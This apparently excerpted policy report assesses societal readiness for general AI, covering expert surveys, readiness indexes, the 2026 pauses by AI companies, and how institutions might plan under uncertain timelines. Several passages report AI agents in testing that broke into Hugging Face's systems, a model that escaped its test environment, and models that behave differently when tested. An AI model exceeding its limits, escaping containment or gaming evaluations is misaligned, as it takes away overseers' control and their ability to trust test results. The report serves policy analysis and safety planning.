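The difference between the two columns is the most useful result for judging readiness. These experts think that affordable precautions could remove roughly half of the risk in several of the worst areas, and that governments and companies are not yet taking them. The size of the reduction is uncertain, because Saeri and colleagues described the precautions in one sentence and each expert may have imagined a different set. The experts were also judging how well society would cope with whatever AI the next five years bring, and didn't have to assume that general AI would exist by 2030.

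### Misuse and attacks

Being ready for misuse would require defenders to find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers using AI can exploit them, at small hospitals and rural water companies as well as banks. Companies that sell dangerous materials would have to check their customers, and governments would have to respond to an attack within hours.

American security officials do not think their institutions are ready for general AI yet. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The institute invited 350 people and received 111 responses between April 30 and July 15, 2026. 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The median respondent expected general AI by 2032, and 72% put misuse by adversaries among the three greatest AI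 threats to national security.

When asked about the main gaps in the country's defenses, 59% of respondents chose the speed of response, 48% chose laws and regulations, and 38% chose coordination between government and companies. These are mostly organizational problems, which better technology wouldn't fix. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

Of the 42 respondents who answered a section on cybersecurity, 81% thought AI would also improve every kind of defense they were asked about, but 57% expected it to favor attackers in the near term. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the survey. He worried that large companies and the federal government would get the best defensive tools while many smaller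 organizations went without. Attackers can choose the weakest target, so strong defenses at banks would do little to protect a town's water supply.

### Loss of control

For society to be ready for a loss of control, someone would have to test whether a system might evade its operators, notice if it did, and have both a reliable way to stop it and the authority to do so. Policymakers can begin to build this readiness before the threat is serious, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

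The security officials doubted that much of it exists. They said the US government lacks the staff and equipment to test AI systems independently, so it has to rely on the companies selling them. They also knew of no process for deciding what to do when a warning sign appears. Some other countries have done more. Britain, for example, has a public AI Security Institute that tests leading models.

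The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass them and still be unsafe to use, even if the testers are good.

Respondents in the security survey disagreed about how likely a loss of control is. The median answer was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Respondents also split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. Of the 42 respondents in the cybersecurity section, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI agent that had exceeded its limits. Nearly half said that regaining control would depend entirely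 on how operators had set up the system.

Some descriptions of these results overstate them. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili told the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would escape human control within ten years, but the median estimate was 33%, so most respondents thought it more likely that AI would not. The report's foreword also claims that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is fewer than a third of all respondents. About nine of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, so their estimates could be slightly above or below it.

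The survey closed just before the public learned that AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Respondents might be more pessimistic now. The incident supports their concern that operators may not be able to keep agents within limits, though a break-in during a test is much less serious than a permanent loss of control.

### Lost jobs and lost incomes

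A society ready for general AI could support people whose work the AI replaced, either through other jobs or through an income that didn't depend on having a job. Most existing programs depend on other jobs being available. American states typically pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, which makes sense if most people can find new work within a few months. Retraining makes sense if employers will need people for the new job. If general AI could do the new job too, and more cheaply, neither program would be enough.

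A country would also need a way to pay for more generous support. Governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages, and that revenue would shrink just as more people needed help. Some experts canvassed by Elon University in North Carolina proposed changing taxes so that employers have less reason to replace people.

Experts in the MIT and Queensland study estimated an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment, even with pragmatic safeguards. One participant argued that AI would take jobs in some industries while enriching the people who own it, and that inequality already has deep roots. The experts evidently don't think the safeguards they had in mind would solve this, perhaps because most AI safety work concerns the behavior of models rather than the distribution of income.

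Poor countries may be the least ready. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that LEAP's panelists made in June and July 2026. The median expert expects that if AI progresses rapidly, rich economies will grow 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate, and developing economies will grow close to 6%. Growth in developing economies would then be faster than the 4.4% of 2025 but about the same as in the 2000s.

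Some panelists argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, cutting off poor countries' usual route out of low-productivity work. A rich government could tax the companies that gained from AI and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. A poor country might lose jobs while the profits, and the right to tax them, went to other countries.

### Concentrated power

General AI could give great power to the company or government that controls the best systems. In a society that was ready, courts, regulators, competitors and voters could still restrain that company or government. Regulators would need enough technical knowledge to check a company's claims, and the law would need to limit what a government could do with AI against its own citizens.

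Saeri and colleagues cite an argument about why existing restraints on rulers and employers might fail. Both need other people to work, fight or pay taxes, which gives those people some power over them. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI could do their work, refusing would matter less, and rulers would have one less practical reason to obey a constitution, even if its text stayed the same.

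The security officials already worry about dependence on a few companies. Several respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that officials who lack technical knowledge tend to rely on what companies tell them, which lets those companies influence policy in their own favor. The concern is reasonable, but it comes from people who work in or near the agencies that would get more money and staff if others shared it.

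The MIT and Queensland experts also judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to most of the risks, but gave developers and governments the main responsibility for dealing with them. Airline passengers similarly rely on others for their safety because they can't inspect an engine, but airlines and aircraft makers have to follow mandatory safety standards and can be liable for deaths they cause. Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalent rules for AI to be new or missing, so companies have less reason to spend money on protecting users and the public.

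### Schools and courts

If AI could do any written assignment, schools would need to know what is still worth teaching and how to tell whether a student has learned it. Courts would need to recognize fabricated evidence, decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, and hear appeals from people denied a loan or benefit by an automated system. They would also need enough judges and clerks to handle the extra cases if AI made lawsuits nearly free to file.

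Anderson and Rainie (2026) of Elon University studied the related question of how well people will cope with AI. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, they invited more than 4,000 technologists, academics and other professionals to take part between December 2025 and February 2026. They received 386 responses, and 251 people also gave written answers. About 82% thought AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and society's main systems within ten years. When asked how resilient people would be to this change, 45% answered "a little" or "not at all", while about half said somewhat to very resilient.

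The experts' answers about resilience were nearly evenly divided, even though the report's subtitle describes experts as calling for "radical change". The question was about people rather than institutions, and about a larger role for AI rather than general AI specifically. Some of the pessimism may come from how respondents understood "resilient", since many wrote that most people would accept AI's influence passively and so would feel no need for resilience.

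In their written answers, respondents wanted schools to teach students when to trust AI, how it can shape their goals, and how to take responsibility for their own decisions. They wanted governments to guarantee a way to challenge decisions made by algorithms and to require independent safety checks before a system is released. Few countries have all of this in place.

LEAP's experts are less worried about one of the Elon respondents' main fears, that people will stop thinking for themselves. In the spring 2026 survey, 58.3% of them expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. The public was split, with 36.9% expecting people to get better and 39% expecting them to get worse. The experts were much more pessimistic about relationships, with 68.4% expecting people to become worse at forming meaningful ones.

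There is little evidence about courts in particular. The opinions about "legal frameworks" in the security survey concern defense against AI threats, so they don't show whether a county court could handle ten times as many cases.

### What readiness scores measure

In 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published an AI Preparedness Index that rated 174 economies from 0 to 1 on their digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labor policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Singapore scored highest, at 0.80, and the United States scored 0.77. Rich economies averaged 0.68 and low-income ones 0.32.

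The index is a sensible guide to which countries can make good use of today's AI, because a company can't use a chatbot without reliable internet access, and employees with more education will probably find more uses for it. But a high score doesn't show that a country is ready for general AI. The features that help a country adopt AI quickly can also leave it more exposed to its effects. The IMF estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich economies but only 26% in low-income ones. A country could also have excellent broadband and no way to stop a dangerous system. The United States scored near the top, yet many of its security officials think it can't respond quickly enough to attacks or test AI systems independently.

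The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies instead of countries. Independent reviewers judge how each company assesses risks, shares information and plans for more capable systems. Of the eight companies in the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+. No company earned more than a D for existential safety, the section on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

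The Institute is not neutral, since it has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. But the low grades fit Brundage's view that no leading company was ready. They are more relevant to general AI than the IMF's scores, though only to the dangers of misuse and losing control of AI. Even if one company earned perfect grades, governments would still have to deal with unemployment, and a careless competitor could still release a dangerous model.

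### The case for optimism

Most experts on LEAP's panel expect AI to benefit the United States overall. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect, but only 17% of American adults did, and 35% of adults expected a negative one.

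The median LEAP expert forecast that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill about 500,000 people a year by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. The median expert also expected rapid progress to raise American life expectancy in 2100 from 85 years to 95. Many panelists doubted that better treatments alone would save so many lives, because people often die of these diseases for lack of money or a working health system. The panel expected almost no change in how satisfied people around the world are with their lives.

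Society could be unprepared for general AI even if experts' forecasts are positive. Someone who saw an 80% chance of great benefits and a 20% chance of disaster could reasonably answer "somewhat positive" and still think that governments were failing to prepare for the disaster. A positive forecast does count against the stronger claim that unreadiness makes a bad outcome likely.

Other optimists argue that societies become ready for a technology by using it. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert who took part in Elon's canvassing, predicted that the coming change would be humanity's "finest moment" because people have a remarkable ability to cope. Cars are a good precedent. Legislators didn't write traffic laws before there were cars, and would probably have written poor ones if they had. They learned from accidents which rules were necessary while people kept driving.

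This way of learning works when early mistakes are small enough to survive and happen slowly enough to study. Schools can try a new exam for a year and replace it if it fails. Governments can raise unemployment benefits as job losses grow, although they may act late and many families could suffer in the meantime. But a society may not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control of AI. Thierer's argument is much stronger for schools, courts and jobs than for those dangers. It is also weaker if general AI spreads much faster than cars did, because lawmakers would have less time to learn from each mistake.

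### Are these experts good judges of society?

An AI specialist may know what a model can do but have little idea how a welfare office works. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: their participants specialize in risk but have no record of accurate forecasting. Research on long-range forecasts has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the figures in the Delphi study. But one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as killing about 800 million people, rather than the Delphi study's one million, so its estimates should be lower.

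The security officials are better placed to judge institutions, since most have worked in one. When they complain that the Pentagon buys technology slowly or that its databases can't exchange information, they have probably seen these problems themselves. They have less authority on technical questions. Mauro reports that Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity specialist who advised on the survey, was surprised by how strongly respondents agreed that AI increases the risk of biological weapons. She hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have worked in a laboratory. The officials may know more about the people who want such weapons, or they may underestimate how hard the laboratory work is.

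Professional background may affect experts' views less than it seems to. *Introducing LEAP* found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy. Those forecasts were mainly about AI's progress and effects, so these groups could still disagree about whether governments are ready.

A more serious problem is that the people who chose to answer, in all three groups, are probably more worried than experts in general. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited to Elon's canvassing took part, and those who think AI will do little harm had less reason to write an essay about human resilience. The security survey found people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that it may overrepresent people who are interested in AI's risks. The Delphi team looked for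 people who work on harms from AI and let some of them nominate themselves.

But people with a strong interest in AI aren't always the most worried. Many members of LEAP's public panel were unusually engaged participants in earlier studies, and the panel's members were more than twice as likely as the adults in Pew's survey to expect AI to have a positive effect. A study's topic may influence who agrees to take part, with enthusiasts drawn to forecasting AI's progress and critics to assessing its risks.

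The surveys are also less independent than they look. Tkeshelashvili, who led the security survey, is one of the Delphi study's many contributing authors, most of whom took part as experts. The Future of Life Institute supported the security survey and publishes the index that gives companies poor grades. These sources may agree partly because the people involved belong to the same circle.

Experts' specific complaints are more reliable than their probability estimates because outsiders can check the complaints. They can find out whether a government employs people who can test an advanced model, or whether a law specifies who may order a company to switch one off, but they can't check a 33% chance of losing control in the same way. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that several institutions lack basic tools for dealing with general AI, but only weak evidence about how much harm would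 follow.

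## Does a lack of readiness delay general AI?

A technology can arrive before society is ready for it. The United States built and used nuclear weapons in 1945, when hardly anyone outside the project knew they existed, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years later. Governments and companies lack several basic tools for dealing with general AI. Some people conclude that it must be far off, but that assumes general AI can't arrive until society is ready for it.

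A lack of readiness could delay the development of general AI by slowing research. It could delay only deployment, so that the system exists but few people use it. Or it could delay neither, and general AI would arrive on the same date but do more harm. The effect can depend on the kind of unreadiness. A hospital that can't test AI tools will adopt them late, while a water company with weak computer security doesn't delay AI but is easier to attack.

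Courts that are unready in 2026 would have about four years to prepare if general AI arrived in 2030 and about 24 if it arrived in 2050, so their unreadiness is compatible with either date. Poor preparation may also be partly a result of late forecasts, because people who expect general AI late have less reason to prepare for it. To that extent, it adds no new evidence for those forecasts.

A well-prepared society might even get general AI later than an unprepared one. Skilled testers and clear legal authority to halt a dangerous model make a government more ready, but also more able to delay general AI. American security officials said that their government couldn't test AI systems independently, which meant it lacked one way to slow their development.

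### A finished model that nobody can buy

Some delays postpone general AI under one definition but not under another. Suppose a company finishes a system in 2045 that does every job better and more cheaply than people, but a regulator keeps it off the market until 2053. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have arrived in 2045, within the 25-year window. LEAP's version of AGI would arrive in 2053, after the window, because the Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes only commercially available systems.

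Elon Musk expects something like this gap. He endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, restraint will delay AGI as LEAP defines it by more than it delays the underlying technology.

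A withheld model can still be dangerous. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI at the time.

Some proposed laws would mainly slow the deployment of AI, while others could also slow the development of more capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that a US agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators ground aircraft. That power would mainly affect deployment. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would apply only to developers above certain thresholds for computing power and for revenue or research spending. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei,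 proposed risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, which could slow capability as well as deployment.

### Slow adoption and the money for computing power

A lack of readiness would most plausibly slow AI research by reducing its funding. AI companies pay for chips and electricity out of revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue later. If banks, hospitals and government offices can't reorganize around AI, sales could disappoint, investors could withdraw, and training runs could stop growing.

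Slow adoption wasn't holding OpenAI back in autumn 2026. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its computing capacity. But one oversubscribed product can't show that demand will keep up with investment for another decade.

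Investors' confidence was less steady. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offering price within weeks of the company's November stock market debut, then recovered to about $99 on November 30, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A funding shortage caused by a loss of confidence would probably slow OpenAI more than Anthropic, if two accounts of why the companies sped up are both right. In Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic.

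Even so, a funding shortage would have to be severe to delay general AI beyond 2051. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, even a freeze on spending growth adds only about four years.

Financial pressure can also make companies hurry. The essay *We Should Slow Down* (2026) supports the "Pacing the Frontier" petition for slower development, on the grounds that rapid change will strain already fragile social institutions. Its author worries that the two leading companies have to compete for customers, pay their debts and justify their valuations. A company whose sales disappoint may release its next model sooner, with less testing.

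### Electricity, permits and new laws

Data centers need land, building permits and a connection to the electricity grid, so local officials and residents can block them, as with the Texas pause on data-center connections. But a company that can't build in one state can build in another state or country, or generate its own power. Local opposition would have to spread very widely to slow the whole industry.

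Suppose, as an extreme case, that no company anywhere could add computing power for two years. At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, effective compute would grow ninefold during the halt, through better algorithms alone, instead of the usual hundredfold. The industry would normally achieve a ninefold increase in just under a year, so the halt would delay it by about one year.

The halt would cause a longer delay if researchers needed new machines to find better algorithms. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the delay would be about 20 months. Chan and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether researchers need new machines for this work. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they have sometimes extrapolated successfully from very small ones.

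New laws could delay general AI more than a shortage of electricity could. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. The permanent ban could cover general AI, at least under HLMI's requirement that machines do every task better than people. It is much less clear whether the ban would cover a system that only matched people.

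Passing such a law would be hard. President Trump could veto it until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress. Companies also lobby. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, points out that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei asks for considerably more in his essays, and Bullock argues that people should judge Anthropic by its actions.

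### What the pauses of 2026 held back

Deliberate restraint is the best-documented brake on AI in 2026:

| Step | Announced or reported | Stage it slowed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of its frontier training | August | Capability | Two weeks for most of it; its largest planned run restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | September | Capability | Unclear whether it had ended by December 1 |
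| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Deployment | A successor was out by late November |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | November | Capability | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic adopted a wait before new models help build others | November | Capability | 14 days for each model |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. The September pause followed further security failures, and OpenAI said it put the company at a serious competitive disadvantage. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* notes that it was unclear in early December whether this pause was still in effect.

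OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, but customers waited less than two months for a more capable model. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by Thanksgiving. According to the newsletter thezvi, the new model was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model. That may affect capability progress more than delaying a public release, because a company can still use an unreleased model for research.

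A pause doesn't always delay capability by its full length, because researchers can keep studying better methods while a training run is on hold and use what they find in a later run.

The companies said they took these steps mainly for reasons of security, monitoring and alignment, which means getting AI to behave as people intend. Their own lack of readiness has therefore slowed them a little, but there is no comparable sign that the condition of schools, courts or welfare offices has slowed them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down mainly to let safety research catch up, and treats more time for public deliberation as a welcome side effect.

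### How a waiting period works

Amodei's 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. A company would wait two weeks before using a new model to develop the next one.

At the present pace, losing 14 days per model would hardly change the date of general AI. If a company produces a new model every 120 days and needs ten more generations to reach general AI, the delay would total 140 days. A 90-day wait before each model, the longest that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, would add about two and a half years. Both figures are upper limits, because older models can keep helping with research during the wait.

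The wait would matter much more if AI development became very fast. If a model could build its successor in two days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 16 days and make progress eight times slower. A company that observed a 14-day wait could go through at most about 26 generations a year, or about four with a 90-day wait.

Critics think the limit is too high. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety, said the proposals would still let progress accelerate dramatically from its current rate. The limit of four generations a year supports his point, because it allows a pace a little faster than the 120-day cycle in the example.

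OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want shared standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with the limit rising as safety methods improve. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how anyone would enforce the limit. A limit set above human ability would permit general AI, so this proposal might not delay it.

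Pachocki's version could take effect earlier. He wants AI developers to agree on a ceiling for capability and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. One metric he proposes is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Exame points out that laboratories use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that training after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore comply with a perplexity limit and still make progress toward general AI.

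### Research that needs no public adoption

Chan and colleagues note that AI companies use AI research tools internally first and could automate much of their research before outsiders knew. They cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. That increase did not require schools or courts to change.

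They also use a quantity called *r* to compare the help that better AI gives to research with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Once AI does all the work of AI research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and that shortages of computing power or good training data could slow progress. The calculation doesn't include public readiness, except where it affects the supply of money and machines.

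The main weakness of the argument that slow institutions will delay general AI is that a handful of laboratories could build it with tools nobody else uses. Electric motors, by contrast, had to enter thousands of factories before they transformed manufacturing. The laboratories would still need outside money.

### Why companies and states keep going

If a company slows down alone, a competitor may overtake it. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times describes this gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. It suggests that companies would accept more restraint if their rivals had to do the same.

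AI companies can't easily arrange a slowdown among themselves. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint slowdown could look like one. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) treats this as a real risk for companies that sign safety agreements. Amodei also says that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support.

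In 2026 neither the US nor the Chinese government backed a slowdown in AI development. Trump rejected one, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The two countries have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't commit either country to slower development.

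Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the American lead over China is large enough to make this objection fairly weak, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer matters because a treaty could overcome the objection that a pause is infeasible, but not the objection that it is undesirable.

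### More harm on the same date

If society's unreadiness does little to slow AI development, its main effect is to make the arrival of general AI more dangerous. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Faster AI would therefore help attackers more than defenders. Spare vaccine factories would reduce the harm to a country but wouldn't change when general AI arrives.

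The harm could also begin well before general AI. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own estimate, made while arguing for a policy.

Not all risks grow this way. In computer security, AI can find and repair weaknesses as fast as it can exploit them, so defenders could keep up if they had the tools and used them. AI might also surpass people in a few fields long before it surpasses them in general, which would give institutions some warning.

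Unreadiness alone did not delay general AI, but it could allow a harmful accident that does. The Hugging Face break-in hurt no one, yet it contributed to two of the pauses and to Amodei's change of mind. A disaster that killed thousands of people might lead to much stricter laws, which would delay general AI.

### The effect of a delay on the chance by 2051

Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That delay would make little difference to the chance of general AI by the end of 2051, but if those models would otherwise arrive in 2028, it could double the time left to prepare.

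Moving the whole forecast of LEAP's experts later lowers the chance slowly:

| Delay | Chance of AGI by the end of 2051, from LEAP experts' forecasts |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| 2 years | 38% |
| 5 years | 33% |
| 10 years | 24% |
| 12 years | 20% |

These figures assume that the chance of general AI rises in a straight line between the dates that the Forecasting Research Institute published. Anthropic's six-week delay would lower the chance by less than a fifth of a percentage point, even if the company never made up the lost time and every competitor waited too. A delay of about 12 years would halve the experts' estimate.

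People who expect general AI sooner have even less reason to think a delay would push it past the 25-year window. In August 2025, forecasters on the harder Metaculus question gave a 75% chance of arrival by December 2041. If every date in that forecast moved back ten years, there would still be a 75% chance of arrival by December 2051.

Lowering the LEAP figures to account for delay may also count some of that delay twice. Panelists answered in April and May 2026, before the pauses, but some of them had probably already allowed for regulation, public opposition and cautious companies. Only restraint beyond what they expected should lower the estimate.

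### Restraint that could last for decades

A few technologies have faced lasting restraint. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that they cloned a baby, even though scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. But few people want a cloned child, and cloning one has no military use. General AI would be worth far more to companies and governments. The ban on biological weapons is a closer comparison, because states thought such weapons might be useful. It took effect in 1975, and the Soviet Union secretly continued a large program for years afterward.

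A lasting halt to general AI would therefore have to include every country able to build it, and each would need a way to check on the others. Large data centers are easier to check than germ laboratories were, because they use a lot of power and rare chips. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing tools to verify such agreements and ways to pause particular kinds of work in data centers.

A fixed limit on computing power would weaken as algorithms improved. Suppose that general AI needs a training run 1,000 times larger than a treaty allows. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation required to a third of the previous year's level, a run within the limit would be enough after a little over six years. If the requirement fell by only a third each year, it would take about 17 years. To keep delaying general AI past 2051, a treaty would probably have to lower its limit repeatedly or restrict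 research on algorithms, which is much easier to hide than a data center. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also expects the computing power needed for dangerous models to fall, and wants its proposed rules to move toward measuring capability directly.

Support for the treaty would also have to survive changes of government, and it might weaken if years passed without an accident. The promise of new medicines would give people a respectable reason to end the treaty. No agreement that existed in December 2026 came close to meeting these conditions.

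But such a treaty is possible, and it could reduce the chance of general AI within 25 years more than the shorter pauses would. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of no extra delay, a 20% chance of a two-year delay and a 10% chance of a worldwide ban that starts soon and holds past 2051. The estimate based on LEAP's experts would fall from 41% to between 36% and 37%. The possible ban would account for about four points of the fall, and the possible two-year delay for less than one.

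## How should institutions prepare when the date is so uncertain?

An institution that needs 12 years to prepare for general AI has to start by 2038 if the technology arrives in 2050, but had to start by 2023 if it arrives in 2035. An institution that needs only one year can still wait in either case. An institution therefore has to know how long its preparations will take, as well as when general AI might arrive.

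### Preparation time against arrival time

Many preparations are slow. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Suppose a country plans to secure its water and power systems, train inspectors and rebuild its unemployment insurance, and expects the work to take 12 years. The forecasts of LEAP's experts imply roughly a 20% chance of general AI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The table shows the chance that general AI arrives before the work is finished, with a faster six-year program for comparison:

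| Program begins | Chance that general AI comes first, 12-year program | Chance that general AI comes first, 6-year program |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% (finishes in 2039) | Below 20% (finishes in 2033) |
| 2032 | 29% (finishes in 2044) | Just under 20% (finishes in 2038) |
| 2038 | 40% (finishes in 2050) | 29% (finishes in 2044) |

The 29% figures are based on the assumption that the chance rises in a straight line between 2039 and 2050. Starting the 12-year program in 2038 instead of 2027 doubles the chance that it finishes too late. Shortening the program to six years helps as much as starting it six years earlier.

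People who expect general AI sooner may need a different program as well as an earlier start. Under the August 2025 Metaculus forecast, a 12-year program begun in 2027 would have about a two-in-three chance of finishing too late. Someone who trusts that forecast should put quick measures first, even if slower ones would eventually give better protection. Sarma and colleagues similarly say that under the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be finished in time.

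An early start also has to be worth its cost. Suppose being caught unprepared would cost the country $100 billion, and only a finished program would prevent the loss. Starting in 2027 instead of 2038 lowers the chance of being caught unprepared by 20 percentage points, which saves $20 billion on average, so the early start is worthwhile if its extra costs are lower than that. Those costs include 11 more years of upkeep and any work officials have to redo because they prepared for the wrong kind of AI.

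### Planning without choosing a year

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios, as military planners do. Planners choose situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, and work out a response to each without waiting for experts to agree on the probability of a war. An employment ministry could write one plan for general AI in 2030 and another for 2050, then see which measures appear in both.

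Institutions can do harm by preparing too late or too early. Late preparation could leave dangerous systems in use without safeguards, and everyone would see the failure. Strict rules adopted too early may burden small companies more than large ones, discourage open research and hold back defensive uses of AI. This harm is harder to see because nobody can count the products that people never built.

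This makes it easy to underestimate the cost of acting early. Sarma and colleagues warn that the argument for caution can justify almost any spending if taken to extremes. The $100 billion example has the same weakness, because replacing that figure with $10 trillion can make a very wasteful program look sensible.

Their solution is to sort policies by how much they depend on the date:

| Dependence on the date | Example | Reason |
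|---|---|---|
| Useful whenever general AI arrives | Hire government staff who can test advanced models | They can assess today's systems as well as later ones |
| Makes sense mainly if it arrives soon | Impose strict safety requirements on developers now | Waiting for better evidence could take too long |
| Makes sense mainly if it arrives late | Wait for job losses before changing workforce policy | There would be time to see the effects and respond |

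A government can begin the first policy without deciding when general AI is likely to arrive. The other two depend on an uncertain estimate of that date, so the government should say what evidence would make it reconsider them.

The evidence institutions should act on depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone can buy it. Workforce measures can respond to falling employment or wages. Support for research should continue throughout, since laboratories and skilled staff take years to build up.

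Institutions can design workforce measures now, even if they wait to pay for them. Sarma and colleagues point out that the money, retraining capacity and benefit systems have to exist before large job losses begin. A legislature could pass a law in 2027 that extends unemployment benefits if employment falls below a set level, and spend little on it until then. Chan and colleagues recommend the same general approach of preparing in advance and acting as evidence emerges.

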